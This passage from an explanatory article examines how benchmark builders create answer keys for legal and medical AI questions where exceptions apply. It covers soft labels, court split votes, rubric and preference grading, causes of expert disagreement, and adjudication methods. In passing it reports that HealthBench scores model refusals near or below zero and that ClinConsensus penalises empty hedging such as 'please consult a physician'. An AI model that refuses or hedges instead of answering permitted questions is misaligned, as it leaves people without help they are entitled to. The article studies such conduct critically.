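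With three experts, the only possible shares of yes answers are 0, one third, two thirds and 1. If 70% of the profession would say yes, all three experts will say yes about a third of the time (0.7³ = 0.34), and the key will show no disagreement. Small panels also reduce the reward for predicting the true share. Against a very large panel, a system that answers "70% yes" would have a soft accuracy of 1.00, compared with 0.70 for a flat "yes". Against panels of three, the "70% yes" answer averages about 0.79 and the flat "yes" still averages 0.70, so the advantage shrinks from 0.30 to about 0.09.

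In their guide, Lubarsky and colleagues advise using at least 15 panellists for important exams and warn that reliability may suffer below ten. They see little benefit in going above 20. This advice concerns the reliability of an examinee's total score over dozens of questions, where errors in the answer key partly cancel out. With 15 experts, the spread of expert answers on any single question remains uncertain.

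Like agreement statistics, soft labels don't reveal an exception that every expert forgot. If ten commercial lawyers all overlook federal agencies, the soft label for the 30-day claim is 1.00, and a system that mentions the exception and answers "80% yes" loses marks. *Pain Management in Older Adults*, which used a script concordance test with a panel of 13 geriatricians, describes its scores as agreement with pooled expert opinion instead of with an external standard. When a statute answers a question, the builder should use it as the external standard.

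### Votes that courts have already cast

Unsettled questions have no such standard, so the case for keeping the spread is much stronger for them. If valid authorities conflict, labeling any one answer correct overstates what anyone knows. The label "unsettled" is accurate, but it doesn't show whether experts divide evenly or nearly all lean one way, and someone deciding whether to pay for an appeal would want to know that.

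Courts record how experts split without any annotation project. The judges in a case all consider the same facts and legal question, so a split vote mostly reflects disagreement among experts rather than differences between cases. Judges also usually publish their reasons. In *Through the Lens of Split Vote* (2024), Shanshan Xu and colleagues collected judges' votes from the European Court of Human Rights, which decides whether states have violated the European Convention on Human Rights. A chamber there has seven judges, so a 5–2 vote to find a violation gives a soft label of 0.71 for violation and 0.29 for no violation. They compared these votes with the confidence of models trained to predict the outcomes and found only a limited match.

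Split votes have limits as an answer key. Panels are small. Judges also deliberate together before voting, so their votes aren't independent and may understate how much doubt there was at first. Split votes exist only for disputes that reached a court, which are harder than most questions people ask a chatbot. A vote also reduces the uncertainty it is meant to measure. Once a court decides an open question 4–3, lawyers normally have to work with the majority's answer, even though three judges rejected it.

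A spread of expert answers can be far from the eventual answer. Six appeals courts had split over a filing deadline in fraud suits like Eisenstein's, and a soft label built from their rulings would have been 0.67 for 60 days, yet all nine Supreme Court justices chose 30. The label was a fair record of the disagreement in 2008, and a system that reported it then would have served a litigant well, especially if it had added that a cautious litigant should file within 30 days. For dates after the ruling, the key should be 30 days.

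## Grading whole responses by rubric or expert preference

In 2008, when the courts were still split, advising a client to file within 30 days was a judgement about risk, which is harder to put in an answer key than a deadline. Some researchers argue that experts should judge whole responses instead of labelling claims, because much professional work depends on such judgements.

In *LegalBench2*, a 2026 abstract, Neel Guha argues that much legal work is better or worse by degrees, and that experts may reasonably disagree about which of two responses is better. Most legal benchmarks grade a response as right or wrong and are built on the assumption that experts agree which it is. The project's website, LegalBench V2, gives the example of a contract clause that is technically correct but doesn't suit the client's tolerance for risk.

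Two camps disagree on how experts should record their judgement. One has them write a rubric before seeing any responses, and the other shows them two responses and asks which is better. Guha belongs to the second camp and criticizes rubrics written for individual tasks, among other methods, for treating quality as binary.

### How HealthBench scores medical advice

The best-known rubric benchmark is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. *TheraAgent* (2026), a paper on treatment planning, reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries contributed to it over a year. The benchmark has 5,000 conversations between a model and a patient or health professional, and National Law Review's *HealthBench* reports 48,562 unique criteria. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models generated most of the conversations, and the median conversation has 11 criteria.

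Each criterion describes something that a response should do, for positive points, or should avoid, for negative points. A model judge checks the response against one criterion at a time. Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *HealthBench-Psych*, describe the scoring:

score = points for all criteria met / total positive points available

Some criteria are negative, so a response that meets them by doing something harmful loses points. Refusals scored near or below zero when Flathers and colleagues tested 20 models on HealthBench's 610 mental-health conversations.

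*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench's rubrics to grade the AI summaries in Google's search results. Of the 41,180 criteria it applied, 85% were specific to one conversation and the rest came from a shared set. About 30% of the criteria described content to avoid.

A rubric criterion can require a condition, a clarifying question or a caveat. ClinConsensus, a Chinese medical benchmark, has a list of 73 general criteria that physicians consult when writing rubrics, and several are well suited to claims that hold only with exceptions. One is whether the response specifies the conditions under which someone should seek emergency care. Another is whether it requests more information when the user hasn't given enough. A third, for responses that don't ask, is whether they explain what to do in each scenario, such as watching a rash at home unless breathing becomes difficult. A response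 that gives self-care advice should also say when that advice stops applying.

The list also discourages empty hedging, such as saying "please consult a physician" instead of answering, or withholding the whole answer because one fact is missing.

### A rubric for the appeal deadline

Suppose a user writes, "I lost a civil case in federal court. Do I have 30 days to appeal?" A rubric in HealthBench's style might look like this, with points chosen for illustration:

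| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Gives 30 days from the entry of judgment as the default | +5 |
| Gives 60 days if the United States, a federal agency, or a federal officer or employee sued over official work is a party | +5 |
| Asks whether a federal body or official was a party | +3 |
| Warns that some motions after judgment, such as a timely request for a new trial, restart the clock | +3 |
| Explains that the notice of appeal goes to the district court | +2 |
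| Uses plain language | +2 |
| Gives 30 days as the deadline without any condition | −6 |
| Says only that deadlines vary, without giving one | −4 |

The positive points add up to 20. A plainly worded "Yes, you have 30 days from the entry of judgment" earns 5 + 2 − 6 = 1 point, or 5%. A response that gives both deadlines in plain language and asks who the parties were earns 15 points, or 75%.

A more polished response might give the 30 days, warn about new-trial motions and explain where to file, all in plain language, but never mention federal parties. It would earn 12 points before deductions. It is unclear whether it would lose 6 for giving the deadline "without any condition", because it does give a condition, but not the one that matters to someone who lost to Veterans Affairs. Its score would be 30% if the judge deducts the points and 60% if the judge reads the criterion literally.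 Naming the federal parties in the criterion would remove the ambiguity.

Scoring of this kind is compensatory, so points earned elsewhere can offset a missed exception. How much they offset it depends on the weights, which experts don't always choose well. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, found that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics gave more weight to the less essential requirements. However, the "expert panel" that decided what was essential was five personas simulated by a language model, so someone should repeat the test with real experts.

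### Requiring a minimum number of criteria

ClinConsensus tries to limit compensation with a threshold. Each of its 2,500 cases has 30 yes/no criteria of equal weight, and a response that meets fewer than 10 earns nothing. Above that, credit rises in equal steps:

credit = max(0, criteria met − 9) / 21

A response that meets 9 criteria therefore earns 0, one that meets 10 earns 5% and one that meets 15 earns 29%.

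To set the threshold, Zheng and colleagues had physicians write answers to 285 of the cases and other physicians grade them. The answers met 10.19 criteria on average, so they set the threshold at 10. But the median was 9, so at least half of the physicians' answers fell below the threshold and would have received no credit. The threshold may be useful for comparing models, but it isn't a minimum standard for safe advice, and Zheng and colleagues don't present it as one.

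The researchers tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken. The models met between 39.6% and 52.1% of the criteria but earned only 17.8% to 32.9% of the credit when the threshold was applied. Zheng and colleagues interpret this gap as a sign that many responses meet scattered criteria without covering enough of the case. The gap is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the scoring formula alone produces a gap of about this size. If every response met exactly 52.1% of its criteria, well above the threshold, the credit would still be only about 32%.

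Models met 60.2% of the general criteria, such as those on communication and disclaimers, but only 38.8% of those about the clinical content of a particular case. Medication interactions and contraindications, where general treatment advice has exceptions, were among the weakest areas, with average credit of 17.8%, compared with 36.5% for extracting information from clinical documents.

The threshold penalises answers that cover little, but it doesn't treat a missed exception as worse than any other omission. A response that omits only a dangerous contraindication meets 29 of the 30 criteria and earns 95%. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights don't reflect how serious an error is, and leave penalties for unsafe advice to future work.

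A rubric can address this more directly by making the exception a mandatory criterion. *KWBench* (2026) gives a score of zero to any response that misses a mandatory criterion, however good the rest is. One of its examples is a contract review that overlooks the liability clause. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) similarly defines failures that force the lowest score.

A stricter option is to make every criterion mandatory. Harvey, a legal AI company, has released a benchmark with more than 1,200 tasks and 75,000 criteria. In *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026), Artificial Analysis describes its own version, in which the main score is the share of tasks where a response meets all the criteria. A response then can't make up for a missed exception with points on other criteria, but missing a minor criterion lowers the score as much as missing a deadline.

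### Asking lawyers which response is better

Supporters of grading by preference doubt that experts can list in advance everything that makes a response good. They also cite the psychologist L. L. Thurstone's 1927 observation that people are more reliable when comparing two things than when scoring one by itself.

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on 30 legal tasks from an earlier Harvey benchmark, such as revising an indemnification clause in the client's favour and drafting questions for prospective jurors. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote responses at three intended quality levels, "excellent", "good" and "intermediate". The prompt set the level for depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, willingness to take a position and nuance all at once.

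Fifty-one lawyers, with a median of 10 years' experience, then judged the responses. On one task, a lawyer scored three responses, one from each level, with a rubric. On the next, the lawyer compared three responses in pairs, choosing the better of each pair with no ties allowed. Yang and colleagues collected 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences, and checked how well each method recovered the intended order.

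| | Preferences | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Win rate of the higher-level response | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per evaluation | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

To calculate the rank correlation, Yang and colleagues pooled the lawyers' judgements on each task and ranked the three levels. A correlation of 1 means that the ranking matched the intended order, and −1 means that it was reversed. For rubrics, they ranked the levels by average score. For preferences, they used the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates a strength θ for each level from how often it wins:

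P(A beats B) = exp(θ_A) / (exp(θ_A) + exp(θ_B))

The win rate measures individual judgements, with ties between rubric scores counting as half, so guessing would give 50%.

Pooling explains how preferences could correlate almost perfectly even though individual lawyers chose the intended response only two times in three. On average, 17 lawyers judged each pair of levels on each task. If each is right 67% of the time and they judge independently, the majority will be right about 93% of the time. Pooling helps rubrics only if their criteria distinguish between the levels. Otherwise, adding graders only makes the same uninformative totals more precise.

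Preferences had the higher win rate at every level of experience, but the advantage was smallest among lawyers with at least 20 years in practice (55.7% against 50.6%). Eight model judges also recovered the order better with preferences, though model judges make errors too.

### Length, prompting and the supplied rubrics

The result depends heavily on length. The higher-level response was longer in 99.3% of the original comparisons. To test the effect of length, Yang and colleagues generated new lower-level responses that were longer than the "excellent" ones and asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 pairs again. The "excellent" response's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

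If being longer helps a response as much as being shorter hurts it, the midpoint of those two figures, 57.0%, estimates the win rate with length balanced. By that estimate, about two-thirds of the original advantage over guessing is associated with length. The balanced figure is close to the rubrics' 54.2%, but the two come from different sets of comparisons, and length may have affected the rubric scores too. Preferring longer answers isn't necessarily a bias, since a legal answer may be longer because it covers more exceptions. Rewriting the responses may also have changed their quality in other ways.

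Another limitation is that the intended order comes from instructions to one model. A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience found the resulting differences realistic, but the prompts raised or lowered all six qualities together, while real work is often strong in one respect and weak in another. This matters for partial truths because the prompt's definition of nuance includes handling exceptions. The "excellent" responses may well have covered more exceptions, but they were also supposed to be deeper, clearer and more decisive, so we can't tell from the lawyers' choices whether they noticed the exceptions.

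The rubrics may also have been a poor match for this test. Legal experts wrote them for Harvey's 2024 benchmark and other experts reviewed them, but nobody designed them to separate these three levels. Each task has between 2 and 26 criteria. In about three-quarters of comparisons on a single positive criterion, the higher- and lower-level responses got the same points. Yang and colleagues examined five of the rubrics and found that 67 of 84 items matched one of the six qualities, usually completeness.

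A tie on a criterion can be correct, for example when all three responses identify the right contract clause. The correlation of 0.150 therefore shows that these rubrics ranked these responses badly, but not that the rubrics missed legal errors. Yang and colleagues accept that different rubrics might do better and that rubrics remain useful for showing why one response is better than another.

### What happens to a missed exception

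A preference records which response won, but not whether either was right. If both responses wrongly tell the Veterans Affairs litigant that she has 30 days, a lawyer who has to choose will probably pick the better-written one. The data will then show a win for a response that could lead her to lose her chance to appeal.

Even when experts prefer the response that mentions the exception, they may have chosen it for another reason. In an example on the LegalBench V2 website, the better of two case summaries identifies a fact that limits how widely the ruling applies. It also puts the main holding first and avoids unexplained Latin, so a litigator might prefer it without caring about the limit.

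LegalBench2 aims to collect preferences from several attorneys on tasks in areas including litigation, arbitration and legal aid. Guha wants to use them to build model judges that predict what attorneys prefer, and to produce leaderboards for individual attorneys. The abstract reports no results. Individual leaderboards make sense for questions of taste, such as how aggressively to draft a clause, but the Veterans Affairs litigant has 60 days whichever attorney she asks. If a commercial lawyer gave no credit for the federal exception and an agency specialist did, their separate leaderboards would make a gap in one lawyer's knowledge look like a difference in taste.

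A rubric can record which exception a response missed. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) marks criteria as met, omission, error or, in some cases, partial, rather than just yes or no. On the appeal question, never mentioning federal parties would be an omission, while saying that the 30-day limit applies to them would be an error. A developer might fix the two problems in different ways.

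But a rubric covers only the exceptions its author foresaw. The example above has no criterion for deadlines that fall on a weekend, so a response that correctly moves a Sunday deadline to Monday earns no extra points. Thomson Reuters (2026), which sells legal AI tools, argues that a response can omit an important issue without losing points on yes/no criteria, whereas an experienced attorney would notice the omission. This is a fair criticism of incomplete rubrics if the attorney knows about the issue. *Rubricon* (2026) describes an automated way to fill such gaps by adding criteria for specific caveats, thresholds or edge cases that the existing rubric doesn't cover. It skips points that are vague or purely stylistic.

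Yang and colleagues suggest combining the methods, either by using rubrics to guide comparisons or deriving rubrics from comparisons. For partial truths, deriving the rubric seems more promising. A builder could show lawyers pairs of responses and ask why they chose the one they did. If a lawyer writes "B mentions federal agencies", the builder can check the exception against Rule 4 and add it to the rubric. This could be a quick way to find missing criteria, since the lawyers in JudgmentBench usually needed about two minutes per comparison, while physicians took 8 to 16 hours to write each ClinConsensus case. It would work best with lawyers from different kinds of practice.

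## Whether experts disagree through error, missing facts or real dispute

The choice between the five approaches depends partly on why experts disagree. Errors need correcting and missing facts require a better question, so only a real dispute is a good reason to keep both labels. A few studies have tried to measure how common each cause is.

### Physicians grading medical answers

The largest body of data comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's rubric benchmark, because physicians have also graded many of its responses. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether a response met a particular criterion. The judgements cover 29,511 cases, each pairing one response with one criterion, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of them. About 77% of the judgements were "met", so physicians labelling at random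 at that rate would have disagreed on about 35% of cases. Compared with that rate, the observed 22.5% implies a kappa of roughly 0.36.

Borgohain and Mariathas then divided the variance in the labels. The physician's identity accounts for only 2.4%, so few physicians were much stricter or more lenient than the rest. The criterion accounts for 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% is unexplained.

That 81.8% includes more than disagreement. Because the statistical model has no term for the response, the figure also includes differences in quality, where both physicians agree that one response meets the criterion and another doesn't. By a rough calculation from the overall rates, these differences account for about 20 points and disagreement for about 60.

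Very little predicted which cases the physicians would dispute. Medical specialty, the wording of the criterion and the length of the response hardly helped, and a model given a numerical representation of the whole text did no better than guessing. One of the few useful predictors was the kind of uncertainty in the conversation, which physicians had classified separately for 8,526 of the cases:

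| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Disputed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 (baseline) |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

The odds ratio compares the odds of a dispute in each row with those in the first row. For the last row, it is (28.0/72.0) / (13.2/86.8), or about 2.55.

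This supports the view that builders should write better questions. Physicians disagreed more when the conversation left something out, but not when the medicine was uncertain. If the cases in the last row had caused disputes only as often as those in the first, this subset would have had nearly a third fewer disputes.

The evidence is weak, however. The three categories explain only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Physicians agreed on most cases with missing information, and many disagreements arose where no information was missing. Nobody tested whether adding the missing fact to a conversation changed the level of disagreement, so the conversations in the last row may also differ in other ways, such as having vaguer criteria.

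In the full dataset, 94.1% of the cases had exactly two graders. That is enough to compare averages over thousands of cases, but not to tell whether a one-to-one split in any single case was a slip or a real dispute.

The odds ratio of 1.01 for genuine medical uncertainty also doesn't show that the physicians would agree on a label for the medical claim itself. They judged whether a response met a criterion, not which treatment was right. Two doctors who would treat a patient differently can easily agree that a response describes the evidence as mixed.

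We also don't know how much of the disagreement came from slips, because no physician graded the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-read breast biopsies and repeated their own diagnosis of atypia, a borderline finding, only 53% of the time. They suggest this kind of inconsistency could make up 20% to 40% of the unexplained variance in HealthBench.

### Law students marking exceptions

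*Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation* gives more direct evidence about slips. Eight third-year law students, working in groups of two or three, marked passages in 200 provisions of EU legislation after more than ten rounds of training. The researchers then told them where their labels conflicted, but not what the others had chosen, and asked them to reconsider without consulting each other.

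| Passage to mark | Alpha before | Alpha after |
|---|---|---|
| Text of an exception | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Scope of a rule | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Prohibition | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| "If" part of a conditional | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| "Then" part of a conditional | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Right | 0.50 | 0.46 |

Agreement on exceptions improved after the revision, and most of the early disagreement seems to have come from two students overlooking exceptions that the third had found. Their counts rose from 26 to 37 and from 23 to 37, while the third student's went from 38 to 39. They did get a hint, since a student who had marked nothing in a passage and learned of a conflict there could guess that someone else had marked something. But most exceptions are easy to verify once a reader knows where to look.

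A second look didn't improve agreement on the "then" part of conditionals. One student went from marking 921 passages to 872, and another went from 918 to 1,018. Many of their disagreements were about where to draw boundaries. For example, if the Commission must assess an application and approve it within nine months, a reader could count one rule or two. Neither count would show a misunderstanding of the law, though the guidelines could set a convention.

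Some disputes about exceptions remained because the students saw only one provision at a time. One provision let traders go on selling existing stocks until they ran out. It reads like an exception, but the students couldn't check whether there was a general rule it departed from. Another dispute was about a regulation that entered into force 20 days after publication, but one article, "however", applied to some people from July 2017. Whether this is an exception depends on whether entering into force and applying are the same thing, and lawyers can reasonably differ about that. So the students' disagreements about exceptions included oversights, missing context and at least one real dispute.

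The students also labelled 20 of the provisions a second time. For conditionals, one student's second labels had a kappa of −0.08 with their first, although the first had agreed well with both colleagues' labels (0.71 and 0.79). The study attributes this to the students considering more than one labelling justified. Fatigue at the end of a long project would explain it equally well, and 20 provisions are too few to tell which explanation is right.

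The researchers hoped to isolate the real disputes by having a team member correct the remaining mistakes. Alpha then rose to 0.89 for exceptions and 0.96 for scope, but they suspect that he partly replaced the students' readings with his own.

### Where two human-rights lawyers differed

In *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023), Shanshan Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and colleagues asked two specialist lawyers to read the facts of 40 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. For each article of the Convention that the applicant relied on, the lawyers highlighted the words that affected their prediction of whether the state had violated it. Across the 76 combinations of case and article, the average kappa between their highlights was only 0.24, and the highest was 0.56.

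To explain this, Xu and colleagues grouped the sources of disagreement into six types. The last column below applies their list to answer keys.

| Source of disagreement | Example | What a key's builder could do |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine ambiguity | The law supports more than one interpretation | Record the competing readings |
| Flaws in the text | The summary of the facts is repetitive or unclear | Rewrite the facts |
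| Missing context | The lawyers don't know which part of an article the applicant relied on | Add the missing fact |
| Noise | Careless work or awkward software | Correct the label |
| Subjectivity | Differences in training, experience or personal views | Ask for reasons and sources |
| Change over time | A court changes its case law | Date the item |

Xu and colleagues then tested some of these explanations. Agreement was much lower for allegations missing from the Court's database, which were usually secondary (0.09, compared with 0.28). The lawyers had asked to know which allegations were secondary, because this affected how they read a case. Agreement was also lower for Article 6, on fair trials, which has many parts (0.15, compared with 0.26). But it was higher when the judges' vote was split (0.34, compared with 0.22), even though a split vote should be a sign of genuine ambiguity.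 They conclude that the disagreement came mainly from missing information about the legal context.

The pattern resembles the one in HealthBench, but neither study added the missing information to see whether agreement improved. In this study, secondary allegations may have fewer relevant facts, and kappa penalizes disagreement heavily when annotators rarely use a label. Xu and colleagues also point out that a split vote is an imperfect sign of ambiguity, since the law may have settled by the time the lawyers read the case.

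Lawyers can highlight different words and still agree about the answer. Xu and colleagues report that the lawyers' highlights matched better when their predicted outcomes differed, which would mean that they disagreed about the significance of the same facts. However, the paper's description of how it coded this variable implies the opposite result.

### Asking annotators to explain and then check their labels

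*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) presents a procedure for separating error from human label variation. Four annotators read 500 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first made the second true, false or neither. They could choose more than one label and wrote a one-sentence reason for each. At least a month later, they saw everyone's labels and reasons, including their own, with names removed, and judged whether each reason made sense for its label. A label counts as an error if nobody who chose it still accepts their own reason.

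In one item, the first sentence says that a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents". The second says that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose "neither", since a minimum price doesn't establish the maximum. One chose "true", and one chose "false" because the text says 5 or 6 cents, not $5. The annotators who chose "true" and "false" later rejected their own reasons, so both labels count as errors, although two colleagues still accepted the reason for "false".

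Agreement among the annotators (alpha) was 0.35 at first. It rose to 0.50 when Weber-Genzel and colleagues removed labels whose reasons had been rejected by the same annotators who gave them, and to 0.69 when they kept only labels whose reasons at least two of the other three annotators accepted. Annotators found at least one error of their own in 37.6% of the items. After they withdrew their mistakes, the average item still had 1.50 different labels, down from 1.76. Error and variation were both common, but ordinary items would probably show less of either, because these items came from a set on which earlier annotators had disagreed.

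The rise in alpha is less impressive than it looks, because removing labels that people reject tends to raise agreement automatically. An annotator who withdraws a label after reading the others' reasons may have noticed a mistake or just given in. The procedure also takes a lot of time. The four annotators each spent about 41 hours on the two rounds, a combined 20 minutes or so per item.

A bigger problem with using the procedure for partial truths is that it separates errors from other differences but not missing facts from real disputes. The commercial lawyers and the agency specialist who labelled the appeal claim differently would probably all stand by their reasons, since each reason is sound for the opponent that lawyer had in mind. Both labels would then count as valid variation, although the lawyers don't disagree about anything. A builder could fix this by also asking in the second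 round, "What fact, if any, would change your label?"

Language models could reduce the cost. In *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025), four open-weight models wrote reasons for each possible label on the same 500 items, then scored their own reasons. The models gave reasons for nearly every label, which left many to remove at the scoring step. Discarding low-scoring reasons brought the mix of labels closer to the answers of 100 crowd workers. Removing the errors models identified also improved a classifier's training more than removing the errors humans identified.

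These models are now well behind the best ones, but the more important limitation is that they were meant to match a crowd's answers. That is a reasonable goal for everyday sentences, but it doesn't show whether a label is right in law. The models could still be useful for finding exceptions, because they will argue for any label. A model asked to argue that the 30-day claim is false might bring up the federal-party rule, which a lawyer could then check.

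Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, used the VariErr data to test whether annotators behave as if there is one shared truth or several stable ones. They estimated how much the acceptance of a reason depends on the item, the person who wrote it, the person judging it, and the pairing of writer and judge. If some pairs consistently accept each other's reasons, this suggests they share an interpretation.

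Chew and colleagues conclude that several individual truths describe the data better than one shared truth, but their figures give this mixed support. The variance was largest for the judge (1.16) and the item (0.94), and much smaller for the pairing (0.23) and the writer (0.02). The large judge variance may just mean that some annotators are stricter than others. With only four annotators, the estimates for people and pairs are also very uncertain.

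They also warn that a stable pattern doesn't prove both sides are right, since specialists may form one group and novices another. With the appeal claim, someone using the test could mistake commercial lawyers' shared gap in knowledge for a shared interpretation.

### Dworkin and Hart on hard cases

If lawyers still disagree after a builder has corrected the errors and supplied the missing facts, either some of them are wrong about the law or there is no right answer yet. Legal philosophers disagree about which is true, and this affects what "unsettled" means in an answer key.

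Ronald Dworkin argued that hard cases usually have a right answer. His example in *No Right Answer?* (1978) is a statute that makes "sacrilegious contracts" invalid. Tom and Tim sign a contract on a Sunday, Tom sues to enforce it, and the community is deeply divided over whether signing on a Sunday is sacrilegious. In Dworkin's view, the contract may still be definitely valid or definitely invalid. Lawyers treat "not valid" as the opposite of "valid", with no third category of "inchoate" contracts between them.

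Dworkin also denied that a vague word makes the law itself vague, because judges have principles for interpreting statutes. Under one possible principle, a vague statute changes the law only as far as its words clearly require, so Tom's contract would be valid even if "sacrilegious" is unclear. Dworkin didn't find this principle attractive, but used it to show that a vague word can have a definite legal effect. He thought questions with no right answer were very rare in a mature legal system.

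H. L. A. Hart thought that some cases are open until somebody decides them. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he gives the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but the people who wrote it may never have considered electric toy cars, or decided how much peace and quiet to give up for children's play. Hart calls this feature of rules "open texture". Whoever applies the rule to a toy car has to make that choice, which makes the rule more definite.

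Hart accepted that principles of interpretation reduce the uncertainty, but he thought they could not remove it, because they are general rules that also need interpreting. Dworkin answered that their vagueness is just one more fact for the judge to consider.

On Hart's view, the law itself can be unsettled. A flat "yes" is then wrong, not just unproven, and a court's ruling creates an answer that didn't exist before. On Dworkin's view, "unsettled" usually describes lawyers' knowledge of the law. One side of the dispute is right, so an answer key that keeps both answers contains at least one mistake, even if nobody can yet prove which. A court's ruling may identify the mistake, but the court can also be wrong.

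In the dispute over the word "party" in Rule 4, Dworkin could say that the right answer was already 30 days in 2008, before the Supreme Court ruled in Eisenstein's case. Hart could say that, if the word's meaning really was open, there was no right answer until the Court chose one. Neither view requires the builder to rewrite the nationwide entry for 2008, because a benchmark should grade what a system could justify from the authorities of the time, and those authorities conflicted.

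The difference matters more when a builder is deciding whether to use the label "unsettled" at all. On Dworkin's view, the label would be provisional, and the builder would keep looking for the stronger argument. On Hart's view, more research would sometimes be useless, because the answer depends on a decision that no official has made. Neither view supports marking a claim "unsettled" merely because experts gave different labels. For Dworkin, disagreement doesn't show that there is no right answer. For Hart, a case is open only if there are reasons on both sides and no convention decides between them, so it isn't open merely because one lawyer forgot an exception.

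They also agree that the law sometimes leaves a decision to the judge. Dworkin's examples include whether to adjourn early and what sentence to impose between three and five years. Extending an appeal deadline for "excusable neglect" is partly such a decision, because Rule 4(a)(5) permits a court to grant the extension but doesn't require it to. An entry that says the court "may" extend the deadline is therefore correct on either view.

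In medicine, Dworkin's account of the label "unsettled" usually fits better than Hart's. Whether a drug helps a group of patients doesn't depend on any official's decision, so the label normally means that the evidence is incomplete. Hart's account fits questions about values, such as how much risk of side effects is acceptable for a small benefit.

### A test that would separate the causes

More data on how often experts disagree won't resolve the argument between Dworkin and Hart, since both expect lawyers to disagree about hard cases. But better data could show how much disagreement remains after a builder has dealt with errors and missing facts. Borgohain and Mariathas want more graders for each case, and want physicians to grade the same case twice and flag missing information case by case. Chew and colleagues recommend having annotators label the same items more than once and recording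 their expertise.

A builder could combine these ideas by giving 20 lawyers the same 100 claims. Ten of them, chosen at random, would see versions with the missing facts supplied. Each group of ten gives 45 pairs of lawyers to compare on every claim, whereas most HealthBench cases give only one pair. Two months later, all 20 would label their claims again. The results might look like this, with figures invented for illustration:

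| Comparison | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| Same lawyer, two months apart | 8% |
| Two lawyers, missing facts supplied | 14% |
| Two lawyers, original claims | 24% |

If slips are random, two lawyers who hold the same view will disagree about as often as one lawyer disagrees with their own earlier answer. Slips would then account for about 8 of the 24 percentage points of disagreement. Supplying the facts removes another 10, and the remaining 6 or so come from lawyers who consistently hold different views. With these results, the builder should put most of the effort into writing better questions. If disagreement had stayed at 24% after the facts were supplied, the case for keeping the spread of answers would be much stronger.

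Stable gaps in knowledge could still account for some of the last 6 points. A lawyer who has never heard of the federal-party exception will answer "30 days" both times, even when the question names the Department of Veterans Affairs. The builder should therefore ask the lawyers to cite their sources and then read each other's. A lawyer who reads Rule 4(a)(1)(B) will probably withdraw the 30-day answer, but reading the same authorities would not have ended the 2008 dispute over the word "party".

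## How to settle disagreement, and how often the settled key is wrong

Having lawyers read each other's sources takes time, and most builders settle conflicting labels in quicker ways. The choice of procedure matters most when one expert has spotted an exception that the others missed. Suppose again that two commercial lawyers mark the 30-day appeal claim "holds", while a lawyer who sues federal agencies marks it "exception". Builders have six main procedures for adjudication, which means turning conflicting labels into one:

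| Procedure | How it works | What happens to the lone "exception" |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The most common label wins | It loses 2–1 |
| Statistical weighting | A program estimates each annotator's error rates and weights their labels accordingly | It usually loses, unless test items show that she finds exceptions the others miss |
| Discussion to consensus | Annotators label alone, then discuss each conflict until they agree | It wins if she shows the others Rule 4(a)(1)(B) |
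| Anonymous rounds (the Delphi method) | A coordinator circulates answers and reasons without names, and everyone answers again | It can win if the coordinator circulates her reason as well as her vote |
| Senior arbiter | A more experienced person decides each conflict | It wins if the arbiter knows the exception or looks it up |
| Negotiation weighted by certainty | Annotators discuss the item and say how sure they are, and surer answers count for more | It loses if the other two feel sure |

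### Weighting experts by their record

The standard statistical method, which Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979, estimates annotators' error rates without knowing the true answers. It starts by treating the majority label as the truth. For each annotator, it then calculates a table, called a confusion matrix, of how often they give each label when the truth is "holds" and when it is "exception". It uses these rates to recalculate the probability of each label for each claim, and repeats the last two steps until the numbers stop changing.

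Researchers still build on this idea. *STABLEVAL* (2026), a method for evaluating AI systems, estimates each annotator's confusion matrix and each item's ambiguity, and uses these estimates instead of hard labels. In medical imaging, the STAPLE method weights each annotator by estimated sensitivity (the share of real cases they detect) and specificity (the share of non-cases they correctly leave unmarked), according to *A Survey on Deep Learning for Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2022).

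The method can go wrong when several experts share a gap in their knowledge. Suppose the three lawyers label 100 claims. Seventy have no exception, 20 have well-known exceptions that all three lawyers flag, and 10 have federal-party exceptions that only the agency specialist flags. The program starts by marking those 10 "holds". It then calculates that the commercial lawyers made no mistakes and that the specialist wrongly flagged 10 of the 80 claims marked "holds". Repeating the steps changes nothing, because the program already rates the commercial lawyers as never missing an exception.

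The method wrongly assumes that annotators make mistakes independently. If they did, two lawyers would rarely miss the same 10 exceptions, so the program treats their agreement as strong evidence.

A builder can correct for this by including test claims whose answers someone has checked against the statute. Suppose these show that the specialist finds 95% of exceptions and each commercial lawyer finds 50%, while all three wrongly flag 2% of claims that have none. If 10% of claims have an exception and only the specialist flags one, then:

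odds of an exception = (0.1 / 0.9) × (0.95 / 0.02) × (0.5 / 0.98)² ≈ 1.37

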